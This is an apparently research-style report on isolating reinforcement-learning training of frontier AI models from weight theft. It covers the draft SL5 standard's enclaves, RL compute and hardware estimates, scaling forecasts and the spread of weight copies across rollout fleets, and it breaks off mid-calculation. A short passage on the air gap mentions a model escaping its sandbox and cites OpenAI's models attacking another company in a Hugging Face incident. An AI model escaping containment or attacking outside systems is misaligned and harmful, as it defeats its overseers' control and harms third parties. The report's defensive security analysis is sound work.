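A developer who accepts that RL is large and that no small last stage is left can still isolate its training by putting all of RL behind the boundary, along with the sandboxes, scorers and software that RL uses. The developer would then not have to choose a point partway through the run to begin isolation.

The most detailed public design for this is the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues (version 0.1, March 2026). It mentions RL only in passing, but it puts all work on covered models, from training to use by the company's own staff, on a network with no outside connection. A developer that expects RL to push a model over a capability threshold could treat the model as covered from the first RL step, so that all of its RL would happen on that network.

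### Two zones, one inside the other

The outer zone is an air-gapped network for developing and training models and using them internally. It can cover several sites, including data centres and remote offices in cities such as San Francisco. Each link between sites has at least two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

The weight enclaves are smaller zones inside this network, each in a single building. They are used for training and running covered models and for interpretability research, which examines what happens inside a model. An enclave runs only tested and signed code, and hardware limits how fast data can leave it. Staff in the wider network can still send approved code to the enclave and query its models.

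Researchers write and run untested code all day. A single zone would be simpler, but applying the enclave's rules everywhere would stop most research, and looser rules everywhere would let any of that code run next to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues therefore allow quick prototyping in the wider network. They also put experiments run by AI models there, in confined physical or virtual machines with few privileges.

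Even within an enclave, the design treats the servers that house the AI chips as untrusted. Data stays encrypted until it reaches a chip, which decrypts it internally and encrypts the results before the server can read them. The chip also runs only signed code. An intruder who took over the server's operating system still could not read the weights from the chip's memory.

### One coding rollout inside the design

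Thiergart and colleagues do not work through an RL example, but their rules are specific enough to show where each step would go. The table follows the earlier coding task, in which a model fixes a bug in a calendar library.

| Step | Where it happens | What crosses the enclave's boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Staff import the library, its tests and the container image | A separate staging area, then the wider network | Nothing |
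| The agent worker sends the bug report to the model | From the wider network to the enclave | The bug report goes in |
| The model reasons and chooses a command | Enclave | The command comes out |
| A sandbox runs the command | Wider network | The output goes in |
| A second sandbox applies the patch and runs the tests | Wider network | The patch comes out and the test result goes in |
| The training machines compute new weights | Enclave | Nothing |
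| The rollout fleet receives the new weights | The same enclave | Nothing |

Once the imports have passed screening, none of these steps needs an outside network. If the model tries to install a package that isn't in the image, the request can reach only the developer's internal copies of public software.

The sandboxes have to be outside the enclave because they run unsigned code that the model has just written, so text crosses the enclave's boundary at every turn of every rollout. The bandwidth limit applies only to outgoing data. Every command and patch the model sends counts against it, but even a long error log coming back does not.

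Thiergart and colleagues suggest several ways to save outgoing bandwidth, some of which suit RL better than others. Stripping out the model's reasoning before a response leaves the enclave should work well, since the sandbox needs only the command. They also suggest moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave, but the signing rule prevents this for sandboxes. A third suggestion is to have the covered model write a high-level plan that a less capable model in the wider network carries out. That could work for research experiments, but it is less useful for training a coding agent, which has to practise the detailed steps itself.

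The scheme depends on a covered model being much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave. If it is not, Thiergart and colleagues would require other controls. A single rollout is far smaller than the model, but a training run may produce millions of rollouts (see "How many machines hold the weights during training").

Grading is a weaker point because the tests execute the model's patch. They also have to run in the wider network, and the reward comes from there. An intruder with the kind of access available in Amazon's exposed sandboxes could change the reward, and so influence the weights, without entering the enclave. The developer could keep grading inside the enclave for some other tasks, such as maths problems where a program compares the model's answer with a stored solution. That program never runs model-written code, so staff could test and sign it once.

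The design would also change how people manage a run. If the average reward suddenly collapsed, an engineer could not log in to the enclave and try things out, because of the ban on interactive coding. The engineer would have to work from exported logs or write a diagnostic program and get it tested and signed. Any repair to the training code would need the same testing and signing. This might be tolerable for a mature training system but painful for one that researchers revise every few days.

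### Training across several sites

Weights can travel between enclaves only on encrypted drives, but Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether the rule needs to be this strict. They ask for evidence on whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against the most capable states. If nobody can, they expect the rule to severely constrain or prevent training across sites.

This matters to any laboratory that has no single building with enough power and space for a whole RL run. If the rollout fleet were in an enclave in another city, every weight synchronisation would need a courier.

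Thiergart and colleagues offer only one way around this, a speculative idea in which the sites exchange gradients (lists of adjustments, one for each weight) daily on physical media. The standard does not explain how this would work, but presumably each site would start the day with the same weights, run its own rollouts and updates, and save the total change to encrypted drives. Staff would then combine the changes from all the sites, and every site would continue from the result.

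However, the copies drift apart during the day because each site adjusts the model to suit its own rollouts. Some of those adjustments may cancel out when staff combine them. Thiergart and colleagues cite no experiment that measures how much learning this loses.

A developer could instead compute all the updates at one site and use the others only to produce rollouts, delivering new weights to them on a storage drive each day. Those rollouts would come from an outdated model. If an update took 20 minutes, the other sites would be up to 72 updates behind before each delivery, even if delivery were instant. They would spend part of the day generating rollouts for tasks that the current model could already do.

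A simpler arrangement would keep each model's RL at one site and give the other sites different models to train. The developer's chips would stay in use and no weights would have to move between sites, but the capacity of the largest site would limit the size of any one run. That could be a serious disadvantage for a laboratory whose competitors train each model across several sites.

### A design that nobody has fully built

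There is no public record of a laboratory running the complete design. According to a profile at MATS, a research programme for AI safety, the team behind the standard is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories. The building rules are also still changing. A July workshop agenda from NIST (2026), the US standards agency, lists a talk by Luis Cosio, who co-wrote the standard, on adapting US intelligence agencies' secure-room rules to AI.

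Current chips also fall short of the standard. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a protected area of the server's main processor to keep their memory private, but the standard calls for the AI chip to do this itself. Commercial chip makers also don't design against physical attacks, and current products cannot stop an attacker from chaining approved operations to leak the weights.

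Either a research design from 2024 or a restriction to larger programs that experts have checked as a whole might solve this last problem. Thiergart and colleagues don't yet know whether such methods are practical for training, or whether suitable chips will be available in time. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts from industry, government and civil society. Hardware protection for data in use came fourth among the field's most important tasks, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights came eighth.

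RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic, but it addresses the easier problem of running models that have finished training. RAND concludes that a developer could build an SL5 site for this today using proven technology. The site would strictly divide its systems and use links that physically carry data in only one direction. It would also have fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, and RAND accepts that these limits will make it unsuitable for general use.

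An RL site could copy much of this, but keeping its software fixed would be hard because researchers continually revise the environments and scorers. RAND's work therefore suggests that a small guarded site for finished models is achievable, but it doesn't show that a developer could train a frontier model in one.

Thiergart and colleagues do not present version 0.1 as ready to use, and they invite laboratories to correct it. But waiting for a tested design risks missing the chance to build in security features that chip makers have to include before they finalise a chip. The group that produced the standard also warns on its Institute for Security and Technology web page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, that unless something changes, AI will probably automate AI research before any laboratory reaches SL5.

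### Who may enter the room

The standard sorts staff into five levels of sensitivity, from ordinary employees to the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a background form modelled on the US government's form for security clearances. People at the top two levels and their referees are also interviewed, and the company screens the custodians again every 13 months. Custodians may enter a protected area unescorted, but everyone else, including suppliers and staff at the second-highest level, must have a custodian with them at all times.

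Thiergart and colleagues put all hardware and access points of the air-gapped network in these protected areas, including those in remote offices outside the enclaves. Read literally, the rule means that a researcher in San Francisco who designs RL tasks and never touches the weights would need either the highest level of vetting or a constant escort. The researcher's room would also have to follow the same building rules as the data centre, and nobody could make a video call from it. This removes much of the benefit of having a less strict outer zone. It may be a flaw in the draft, but as written, the burden grows with every researcher whose work moves inside.

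Thiergart had raised similar problems in her 2025 talk. She argued that US government clearances take too long for AI companies, and that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would make staff too unproductive. Many key engineers are not US citizens, and hardly any would agree to move to the desert to work beside a data centre.

The remote offices and private vetting in the standard partly address these concerns, since engineers can stay in the city and the company does not have to wait for a government clearance. But Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the most capable states, and think companies may need government help. They also leave open how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard, and whether a company's own certification of its buildings would provide much assurance.

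### Why accept such a heavy design

Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory close to fully automating its AI research. They expect such a laboratory to get more value from using its models internally than from selling access to them. An air gap would do less damage to that laboratory than to a company that depends on serving customers, because the laboratory's most valuable work could continue inside. The argument is much weaker for a developer that still earns most of its money from customers.

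Putting all of RL inside would also help protect research methods. Thiergart points out that an important algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code, far too small for an outbound bandwidth limit to stop. Final-stage isolation leaves such secrets on connected machines. Moving the research behind the air gap makes them much harder to steal, although employees can still leak them from memory.

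The air gap also limits what a model can do if it escapes its sandbox. The model could not attack another company over the network, as OpenAI's models did in the Hugging Face incident, because the air gap removes the outside connections that OpenAI's training facility still keeps. It would, however, be on the same internal network as the laboratory's research code and the sandboxes that produce the rewards. Thiergart and colleagues expect their defences against state attackers to help with this, but they leave measures specific to misaligned models to later versions.

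## How much compute, hardware and time reinforcement learning takes

A developer that moves all of RL behind the boundary needs a secure site big enough for a complete run. Its size depends on how much arithmetic the run involves, how efficiently the chips do it, and how long the developer will wait. The largest American developers rarely publish these numbers, though some have announced ratios. A few Chinese and open-model developers give hours and chip counts, and outside analysts have estimated some of the rest.

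Analysts usually measure compute in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. Developers more often publish GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip in use for an hour. GPU-hours are more useful for planning a building, because a chip takes up the same space and needs the same protection whether it is calculating or idle.

### What DeepSeek has published

DeepSeek's figures are the most detailed, and they cover a series of related models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts V3's full training at 2.788 million GPU-hours on NVIDIA's H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections. All post-training took 5,000 of those hours, about 0.2 per cent. The 2,048 chips that pre-trained V3 could have done this in about two and a half hours.

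DeepSeek built its reasoning model, R1, on V3. It first trained R1-Zero, which learned to reason through RL alone, on 512 H800s for about 198 hours. Training R1 itself then took about 80 hours on the same number of chips. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a total of 147,000 GPU-hours, including 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data. This is about 5 per cent of the GPU-hours V3 took, and would cost $294,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

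These hours can also be used to check outside estimates. In 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated that R1's RL took about 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, or 20 per cent of V3's pre-training compute. That looks too high, because 512 H800s at full 16-bit speed could do only about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 278 hours, and RL runs at a small fraction of full speed. Eight-bit arithmetic would double the limit, but the chips would still have had to reach about 60 per cent of it to match Epoch's estimate. At a more plausible 10 per cent of the 16-bit speed, R1's RL comes to about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, less than 2 per cent of V3's pre-training compute. An outside estimate for a company that publishes less than DeepSeek could easily be wrong by as much.

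By December 2025, DeepSeek was spending much more. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the model's post-training budget exceeded 10 per cent of the cost of pre-training. That budget covered several RL runs, since DeepSeek trained specialist models in areas such as mathematics and agentic coding, used their outputs to train a combined model, and then trained the combined model with RL as well. DeepSeek attributed the weakness of open models on hard tasks partly to too little investment in post-training, so it had reason to increase its budget further.

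Post-training's share of one company's training budget rose from 0.2 per cent to more than 10 per cent in one year. A tenth of a frontier training budget is a lot of hardware, but still much less than pre-training uses, and final-stage isolation would leave pre-training connected.

### Announcements without absolute numbers

OpenAI's best-known disclosure is a chart from the livestream that introduced its o3 model. The chart plots scores on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, against training compute, and shows that o3 used ten times as much compute as its predecessor, o1. The presenters did not explain what the compute axis measured. Epoch AI argues that it was almost certainly RL compute, because an early version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute already scored about 25 per cent, and a model with so little total training would have done very badly. OpenAI released o3 four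 months after o1, but it gave no absolute compute figure for either model, so outsiders cannot tell how much compute the tenfold increase involved.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave rough figures for spending on RL in a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI. He wrote that this spending was still small at every company, and that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He added that companies were working quickly to raise it to "hundreds of millions and billions".

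Six months later, xAI became the first large developer to say that its RL compute had caught up with pre-training. *Grok 4* (2025) describes using Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 GPUs, to run RL "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute xAI had used before. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* puts the figure at ten times the RL compute of Grok 3. xAI also said its engineers had made training six times more compute-efficient. It did not announce how long the run lasted or how much of Colossus the run occupied.

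The next such claim came from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and trains coding models for it. Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's announcement, reports that the company scaled up RL twentyfold on the same pre-trained model it had used for the first Composer. Digital Applied adds that post-training Composer 1.5 took more compute than pre-training its base model. That ratio is easier to reach with a base model that took relatively little compute to pre-train, so it doesn't imply an especially large cluster.

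For its next models, Cursor switched to a much bigger base, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, which has about a trillion parameters. Cursor reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it trained the model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. Digital Applied (2026) repeats an outside estimate that Cursor's own training accounted for about 85 per cent of Composer 2.5's total compute. I would not put much weight on this figure, and it is not RL's share, because Cursor also continued pre-training the base model on code, as the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes for the preceding version.

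### Small RL stages still exist

Other developers were still far below this scale. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel estimated that Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5 per cent as much compute on post-training as on pre-training. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, they estimated the figure was under 5 per cent at release. Google had increased the amount for Gemini 3, but they still thought it was small compared with other laboratories'.

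*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports one of the smallest RL stages with published hours, for a model from October 2026. RL took 763 of the about 53,000 GPU-hours listed for the released model, or 1.4 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning took more than 17,000. The total excludes discarded runs, tests and the training of the existing base model the team started from, so RL's share of all the computing behind the model is even lower.

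A small RL stage can produce a strong model if the developer first trains it on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI examined two examples from 2025. NVIDIA reported 140,000 H100-hours of RL for Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which Epoch converts to roughly 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than 1 per cent of the compute used to pre-train its original base model. Epoch estimated the share for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning at less than 0.01 per cent. Both models had impressive scores, and Llama-Nemotron's were comparable to those of R1 and o1. Before RL, both companies had fine-tuned their models on reasoning generated by other models, including R1 and o3-mini.

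A thief with a stolen pre-trained checkpoint could use the same shortcut, fine-tuning it on the reasoning of an openly available model and skipping much of the RL that the owner did. The result would probably not match the owner's finished model if that model was well ahead of everything public. But the thief would need less compute than the owner used for RL, and the difference grows as open models improve.

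### Chip counts and run lengths

The published RL runs with chip counts are modest by the standards of pre-training.

| Run | Chips | Length | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800s | 198 hours | 101,000 |
| R1 | 512 H800s | 80 hours | 41,000 |
| MiniMax-M1, RL | 512 H800s | 3 weeks | about 258,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 2,048 H800s | under 2 months | 2,664,000 |

MiniMax, another Chinese developer, put the cost of renting chips for M1 at $534,700, a tenth of what it had expected. MiniMax could rent fewer chips, but a developer that had put up a shielded building based on the original estimate would have built ten times the capacity it needed.

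Any of these RL runs would fit in a small part of an ordinary data centre. For them, the last stage of training was still small as late as 2025. Cursor was working at a somewhat larger scale by the time of its first Composer model, for which it built training software that could scale to thousands of GPUs.

A developer also needs enough computing capacity inside the secure site for more than one attempt. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that post-training the open model of that name took about nine days, with each stage run several times because there is less theory for predicting which settings will work. Four supervised fine-tuning runs, each using 256 GPUs for 36 hours, ran in parallel to compare learning rates (how far each update moves the weights). A site with capacity for only one run at a time would have needed six days. The next stage, direct preference optimisation, trains the model to favour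 the better of two answers. Comparing learning rates there should have taken about 18 hours but took several days because the cluster was unstable. Such faults would take longer to fix inside a secure site.

### Why RL needs more chips for the same arithmetic

In pre-training, the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once, fetching each weight from memory and using it for all of them. In a rollout, the model must finish each token before starting the next. The chip therefore fetches the weights again for every token, and its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. Running many rollouts together helps because each fetch then serves all of them, but every unfinished rollout needs its own memory, and long ones need a lot.

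A coding agent also has to wait for its sandbox to finish running tests. If the training machines need a full batch before they can update the weights, the slowest rollouts hold up everything else. Overlapping the steps, as Amazon does, reduces this delay.

The usual measure of this waste is utilisation, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic speed that a workload achieves. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and 5 to 20 per cent for RL. Its appendix gives a lower range for RL, 1 to 10 per cent. All of these are assumptions for a cost model, and neither RL range was measured on a frontier run.

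If RL achieves 10 per cent utilisation and pre-training 25 per cent, RL needs two and a half times as many chip-hours for the same arithmetic. This makes xAI's phrase "at pretraining scale" ambiguous. If Grok 4's two stages involved equal arithmetic, RL took about 71 per cent of the total chip time. If they took equal chip time, RL did only about 29 per cent of the arithmetic. In both cases, RL used at least as much chip time as pre-training, so it would have been at least as big a job to isolate.

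### Two runs and the buildings they would need

The number of chips for a run follows from a simple formula:

chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × seconds)

Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second for the H800. At 10 per cent utilisation, one chip does about 2.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in 30 days. A run of 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the size of Epoch's estimate for R1, would need about 2,300 chips for 30 days. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which Epoch treated as the scale of the largest training runs in 2025, would need about 195,000 chips for 60 days.

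| Run | Chips at 5% utilisation | At 10% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP in 30 days | 4,700 | 2,300 | 1,200 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 60 days | 390,000 | 195,000 | 98,000 |

NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts. As a rough estimate, doubling that to cover the rest of the server, the network and the cooling gives about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. This excludes the separate servers that run sandboxes. At that rate, the smaller run would need about 3 megawatts and the larger one about 270.

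Three megawatts is the power used by one hall in a commercial data centre. A developer could wall off that hall, or put up a small building for the hardware, with little effect on most of the company. If each rack holds 64 chips, there are about 37 racks to shield.

The larger run needs around 3,000 racks and as much power as a small city, and sites of this size exist. According to Fortune (2024), xAI opened Colossus with 100,000 H100s after 122 days of work. The cluster had doubled in size by the time of Grok 4, and the run would have filled almost all of it. Cursor and SpaceXAI are training a new model from scratch on Colossus 2, which has the equivalent of a million H100s, according to Cursor. The same run would take up about a fifth of that site. Newer chips each do more arithmetic, which reduces the number of racks needed.

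A frontier RL run can still fit on one site, but the site has to be among the largest in the world. xAI built Colossus quickly, but without the shielded enclosures, unbroken walls and vetted construction that the draft SL5 standard calls for. Nobody has shown that a developer could build to that standard at a similar speed or size.

A run that needs an enormous building may still use only a small share of a company's computing. At $2 per GPU-hour, the larger run would cost about $560 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or around $6.5 billion in 60 days. The run would account for about 9 per cent of that 60-day figure. Much of the rest goes on serving customers and on research outside the final runs. Anthropic has not published the size of its RL runs, though. A run ten times larger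 would use most of the company's computing for two months, and isolating it would mean isolating most of the company's chips.

The developer can also use fewer chips by training for longer. If the larger run took six months instead of two, it would need 65,000 chips and about 90 megawatts. A secure site of that size is easier to build, but staff would work under its restrictions for three times as long, and a competitor without those restrictions could finish first.

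### Predicting the return on a longer run

Because a secure site takes years to plan, developers need to know in advance how much RL will be worth doing. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to make this predictable. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on experiments, mostly training a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, and measured how often it solved problems they had held back. The improvement followed an S-shaped curve:

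share of the possible gain achieved = 1 ÷ (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub> ÷ C)<sup>B</sup>)

C is the compute spent so far, C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The possible gain is the difference between the starting score and a ceiling that the score would not exceed with any amount of extra compute.

For their largest test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and used it to predict the model's scores over the next 50,000. The actual scores closely followed the prediction. A similar prediction for a larger model also held, using a curve fitted to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended to 45,000.

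Different training methods had different ceilings. Computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, where 1 would mean solving every problem. Many other adjustments changed only how quickly the model approached its ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs did worse in long ones, so a developer relying on a quick trial could commit an expensive site to the wrong method.

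This work makes it easier to decide how large a secure site should be, because a developer could fit the curve to a small early run and estimate how much compute will be worthwhile. It is less helpful for isolating only the end of a run, because most of the improvement comes earlier. If B is 1 and C<sub>mid</sub> is 10,000 GPU-hours, the model has made 83 per cent of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 91 per cent after 100,000. Isolating the second half of this 100,000 GPU-hour run would protect half of the RL compute but only about 8 per cent of the improvement.

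But the curve applies to a fixed model and fixed training data, and developers often change the data during a run. Cursor selects and creates harder tasks as its model improves, which could prolong the gains. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes steady improvement throughout RL in both the model's average score and its best result from several attempts. The second measure matters because some researchers suspect that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at things it could already do. If RL also extends what the model can do, a late checkpoint is worth more to a thief.

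Some abilities appear late in training. R1-Zero learned to solve easy problems from a standard mathematics test early, while its accuracy on the hardest ones rose from about 55 to 90 per cent. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the model almost never wrote "wait" and reconsidered at first, and did so commonly only after step 8,000. An average score can level off while a particular skill is still developing, and that skill may be the one that matters for security.

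### Whether RL can keep growing

When it examined o3 in 2025, Epoch AI expected RL compute to stop growing tenfold every few months once it caught up with the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. RL compute would then grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. A shortage of suitable problems could slow growth sooner.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the limit is closer. His *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compares two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. One plots AIME scores against the compute the model used to answer, and the other against RL compute. A hundredfold increase in answering compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The RL slope is half as steep, so RL compute would have to increase 10,000-fold to match the gain from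 a hundredfold increase in answering compute.

The o3 graph fits the same pattern. Across o1 and o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 26 to 88 per cent. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 raised the score about as much as letting o1 use three times as many tokens.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord gives a theoretical explanation. In pre-training, a model can learn roughly three bits of information from each token it predicts. In RL with a pass-or-fail score, it learns at most one bit from a whole rollout, and less if it nearly always passes or nearly always fails. A rollout of 10,000 tokens therefore provides at most a ten-thousandth of a bit per token, and longer tasks provide even less. Ord accepts that partial credit could increase this, and that one bit about whether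 a plan worked may be more useful than many bits about the wording of a blog comment.

Scaling up RL nevertheless added little to total training compute while RL was small. If RL uses 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total by only about 9 per cent. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later one multiplies it by nearly ten. Ord thought in November 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to the point where RL matches pre-training. He expected that RL could grow by perhaps another 10 or 100 times before the period of small increases in total compute ended. His October version, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, had allowed only another tenfold increase, which suggests how uncertain the limit is.

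Ord estimates that matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take a million times more RL compute. For xAI, that would mean replacing every GPU in Colossus with five data centres the size of Colossus.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that extra compute for answering often achieves more than extra RL, but disputes the 10,000-fold figure because it rests on a few points from one company's charts, and outsiders don't know the details behind them. Better methods can also change the slope. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise when RL was a tiny part of its costs, and it has probably become more efficient since. Epoch also points out that the cost of reaching a given level of ability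 falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year, thanks to better training, cheaper chips and models that reason more concisely.

I find Epoch's doubts about the exact number convincing, but Ord's argument about cost doesn't depend on that number. Even if RL were twice as efficient as he thinks, a tenfold increase in RL would still make training nearly ten times as expensive once RL dominated the budget. Khatri and colleagues' results support both sides. Better methods made performance rise faster with compute and level off at a higher point, but performance eventually leveled off with every method.

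If Ord is right, the RL stage will level off, but only after it has become very large. A run ten times the size of the 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run would need almost two million chips as fast as the H800 for 60 days, about twice the capacity of Colossus 2. Later improvements would come mainly from letting models think for longer when people use them. That would make a stolen model more expensive to run at its best, which would hinder a criminal gang more than a state.

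If Epoch is right, a developer or a thief could reach today's level of ability with a much smaller RL stage. But the developer probably wouldn't stop at that level, because better returns are a reason to spend more. At Epoch's growth rate of four times a year, a run would be 16 times larger after two years. More efficient chips would offset some of that growth, but a secure site built for this year's run would probably be too small by then.

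The two forecasts differ less for planning a secure site than the dispute suggests, because both leave room for RL compute to grow at least tenfold from its level in late 2025. With that much growth, a developer whose RL compute had already matched its pre-training compute by then, as xAI claimed, would need an RL site several times larger than its pre-training site.

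## How many machines hold the weights during training

Rollouts need complete copies of the model, so a larger RL stage gives a thief more places to steal one from. Pre-training also spreads a model over thousands of chips, but those chips exchange results constantly and need one fast network, so they are usually at one site. A rollout machine can be in another building or on another continent. The isolation boundary must therefore account for where the rollout fleet is and how much data passes between it and everything else.

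### Why rollouts get their own machines

In the simplest layout, the same chips alternate between producing rollouts and computing updates. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 this way, according to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of notes on the model. Updating the trillion-parameter model takes about 20 seconds across thousands of GPUs, according to Moonshot's documentation for *Checkpoint-engine*, the software that loads new weights for rollouts.

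The two jobs take very unequal amounts of time, though. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes how ByteDance delivers weights during RL, reports that rollouts can take more than 90 per cent of training time. *DORA* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 80 per cent. A developer who wants to finish sooner can add chips that only produce rollouts. These can be cheaper or older than the training chips, and ByteDance also uses spare machines that it may reclaim without warning. Companies buy and install GPUs in batches, so the chips best suited to rollouts may be in a different data centre from the training machines.

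### Waiting for the slowest rollout

In a synchronous design, the training machines wait for every rollout in a batch, compute an update and send out the new weights before the next batch begins. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that most devices sit idle under this arrangement. In experiments with coding agents, *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) recorded one rollout that took 7,500 seconds, or just over two hours.

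In an asynchronous design, the rollout machines keep running without waiting for the whole batch to finish. The training machines compute an update as soon as they have enough finished rollouts. New weights can reach a rollout machine in the middle of an attempt, so the model may start fixing a bug with one version of its weights and finish with another. According to *Relax* (2026), a fully asynchronous system called AReaL sped up training by as much as 2.77 times.

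The drawback is that some rollouts are stale, meaning they come from a model several updates old. Slight staleness does no great harm, but too much makes the model learn badly, so developers set a cap. Chen and colleagues allowed rollouts to be up to 16 updates old in two of their runs. Tolerating some staleness also makes distant rollout machines practical, since they can keep working with old weights while the new ones are in transit.

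### Counting the copies

| Run | Training chips | Rollout chips | Groups of rollout chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters | 64 | 192 | 24 groups of 8 |
| Chen and colleagues, the same model in other software | 32 | 64 | 8 groups of 8 |
| Chen and colleagues, GLM-5 | 128 | 128 | 2 groups of 64 |
| Ye and colleagues, test model with a trillion parameters | 768 | 256 | 16 groups of 16 |

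Each group holds at least one full copy of the model. The right ratio of rollout chips to training chips depends on the model and the tasks. In the first run, there were three times as many rollout chips as training chips, yet the training chips still spent 30 per cent of their time waiting. In the GLM-5 run they waited 74 per cent of the time, partly because the model solved 55 per cent of the problems on every attempt and so learned nothing from them. A developer in this position might find better tasks, but it might also add rollout chips, which would mean more copies of the model.

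For the trillion-parameter test, Ye and colleagues built a stand-in model by repeating the layers of a smaller one, because they only wanted to measure the weight transfer. The training chips in this design also produce rollouts and hold another 48 copies of the weights, making 64 in all. New weights reached the separate rollout chips in 3.1 seconds on average. In production, ByteDance sends out new weights at intervals of a few minutes to a few tens of minutes.

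A thief needs only one of the 64 copies, and one copy would fit on two ordinary eight-chip servers. RAND's SL3 rule that several people must approve each new full copy also becomes impractical, because with an update every ten minutes, the 16 groups would receive 2,304 new copies a day. A developer could reasonably treat the whole fleet as one approved location, but then everything in it would need the same protection.

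Any machine in ByteDance's system that holds the current weights can pass them on to another. A restarted machine requests the latest version and gets it from whichever suitable machine is least busy. This makes recovery fast and avoids a bottleneck at the training machines. An intruder who managed to register their own machine could get the weights the same way, so the system that admits new machines needs as much protection as the weights.

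### Rollouts on other continents

An early demonstration was INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters that Prime Intellect trained in 2025. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes how a central cluster computed the updates while volunteers around the world produced rollouts on their own GPUs. Relay servers sent each new 62-gigabyte version of the model to all the volunteers in 14 minutes on average. Each training step took about 22 minutes, so most of the delivery time did not delay training. Rollouts used about 4.5 times as much computing as the updates did.

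Dishonest volunteers might run a smaller model to save money, so each volunteer's software sent back a compact record of the model's internal calculations, which trusted machines checked against the real weights. Prime Intellect did not have to protect the weights from the volunteers, because it had started from an open model and planned to publish the result. A company that used this method to train a secret model would be giving the volunteers its weights.

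Cursor's Composer 2, with about a trillion parameters, is a larger and more commercial case. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes a training job with GPUs in three regions and sandbox servers in four. Fireworks AI, a separate company, produced the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. Each cluster rebuilt the full model from the changes that Cursor uploaded after every training step. Cursor also sent some checkpoints across regions to machines that tested the model during training. A thief could have tried to steal the weights from the training cluster, any of the rollout clusters or the testing machines, and two companies had to secure these systems.

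*AuroraRL* (2026) describes a similar design, with one well-equipped training cluster and rollout machines spread over several cloud providers. Rollouts are easy to distribute because a machine working on one task doesn't need to know what happens in another. But each machine needs all of the weights, so every additional site is another place they could be stolen, with its own staff, suppliers and physical weaknesses.

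A developer with enough chips and power at one site can keep every copy of the weights there during RL and accept some waiting. Even a very large model can be trained without a separate rollout fleet, as Kimi K2 was, by running training and rollouts on the same chips. Companies with scattered capacity and no single large site have the most reason to distribute RL.

### Why the fleet has to be inside

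Suppose a developer puts only the training machines, and not the rollout fleet, behind an outbound bandwidth limit. The model takes up one terabyte, and the developer wants copying it out to take a year, or about 31.5 million seconds.

limit = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 31,500,000 seconds ≈ 32 kilobytes per second

The rollout fleet needs new weights every ten minutes.

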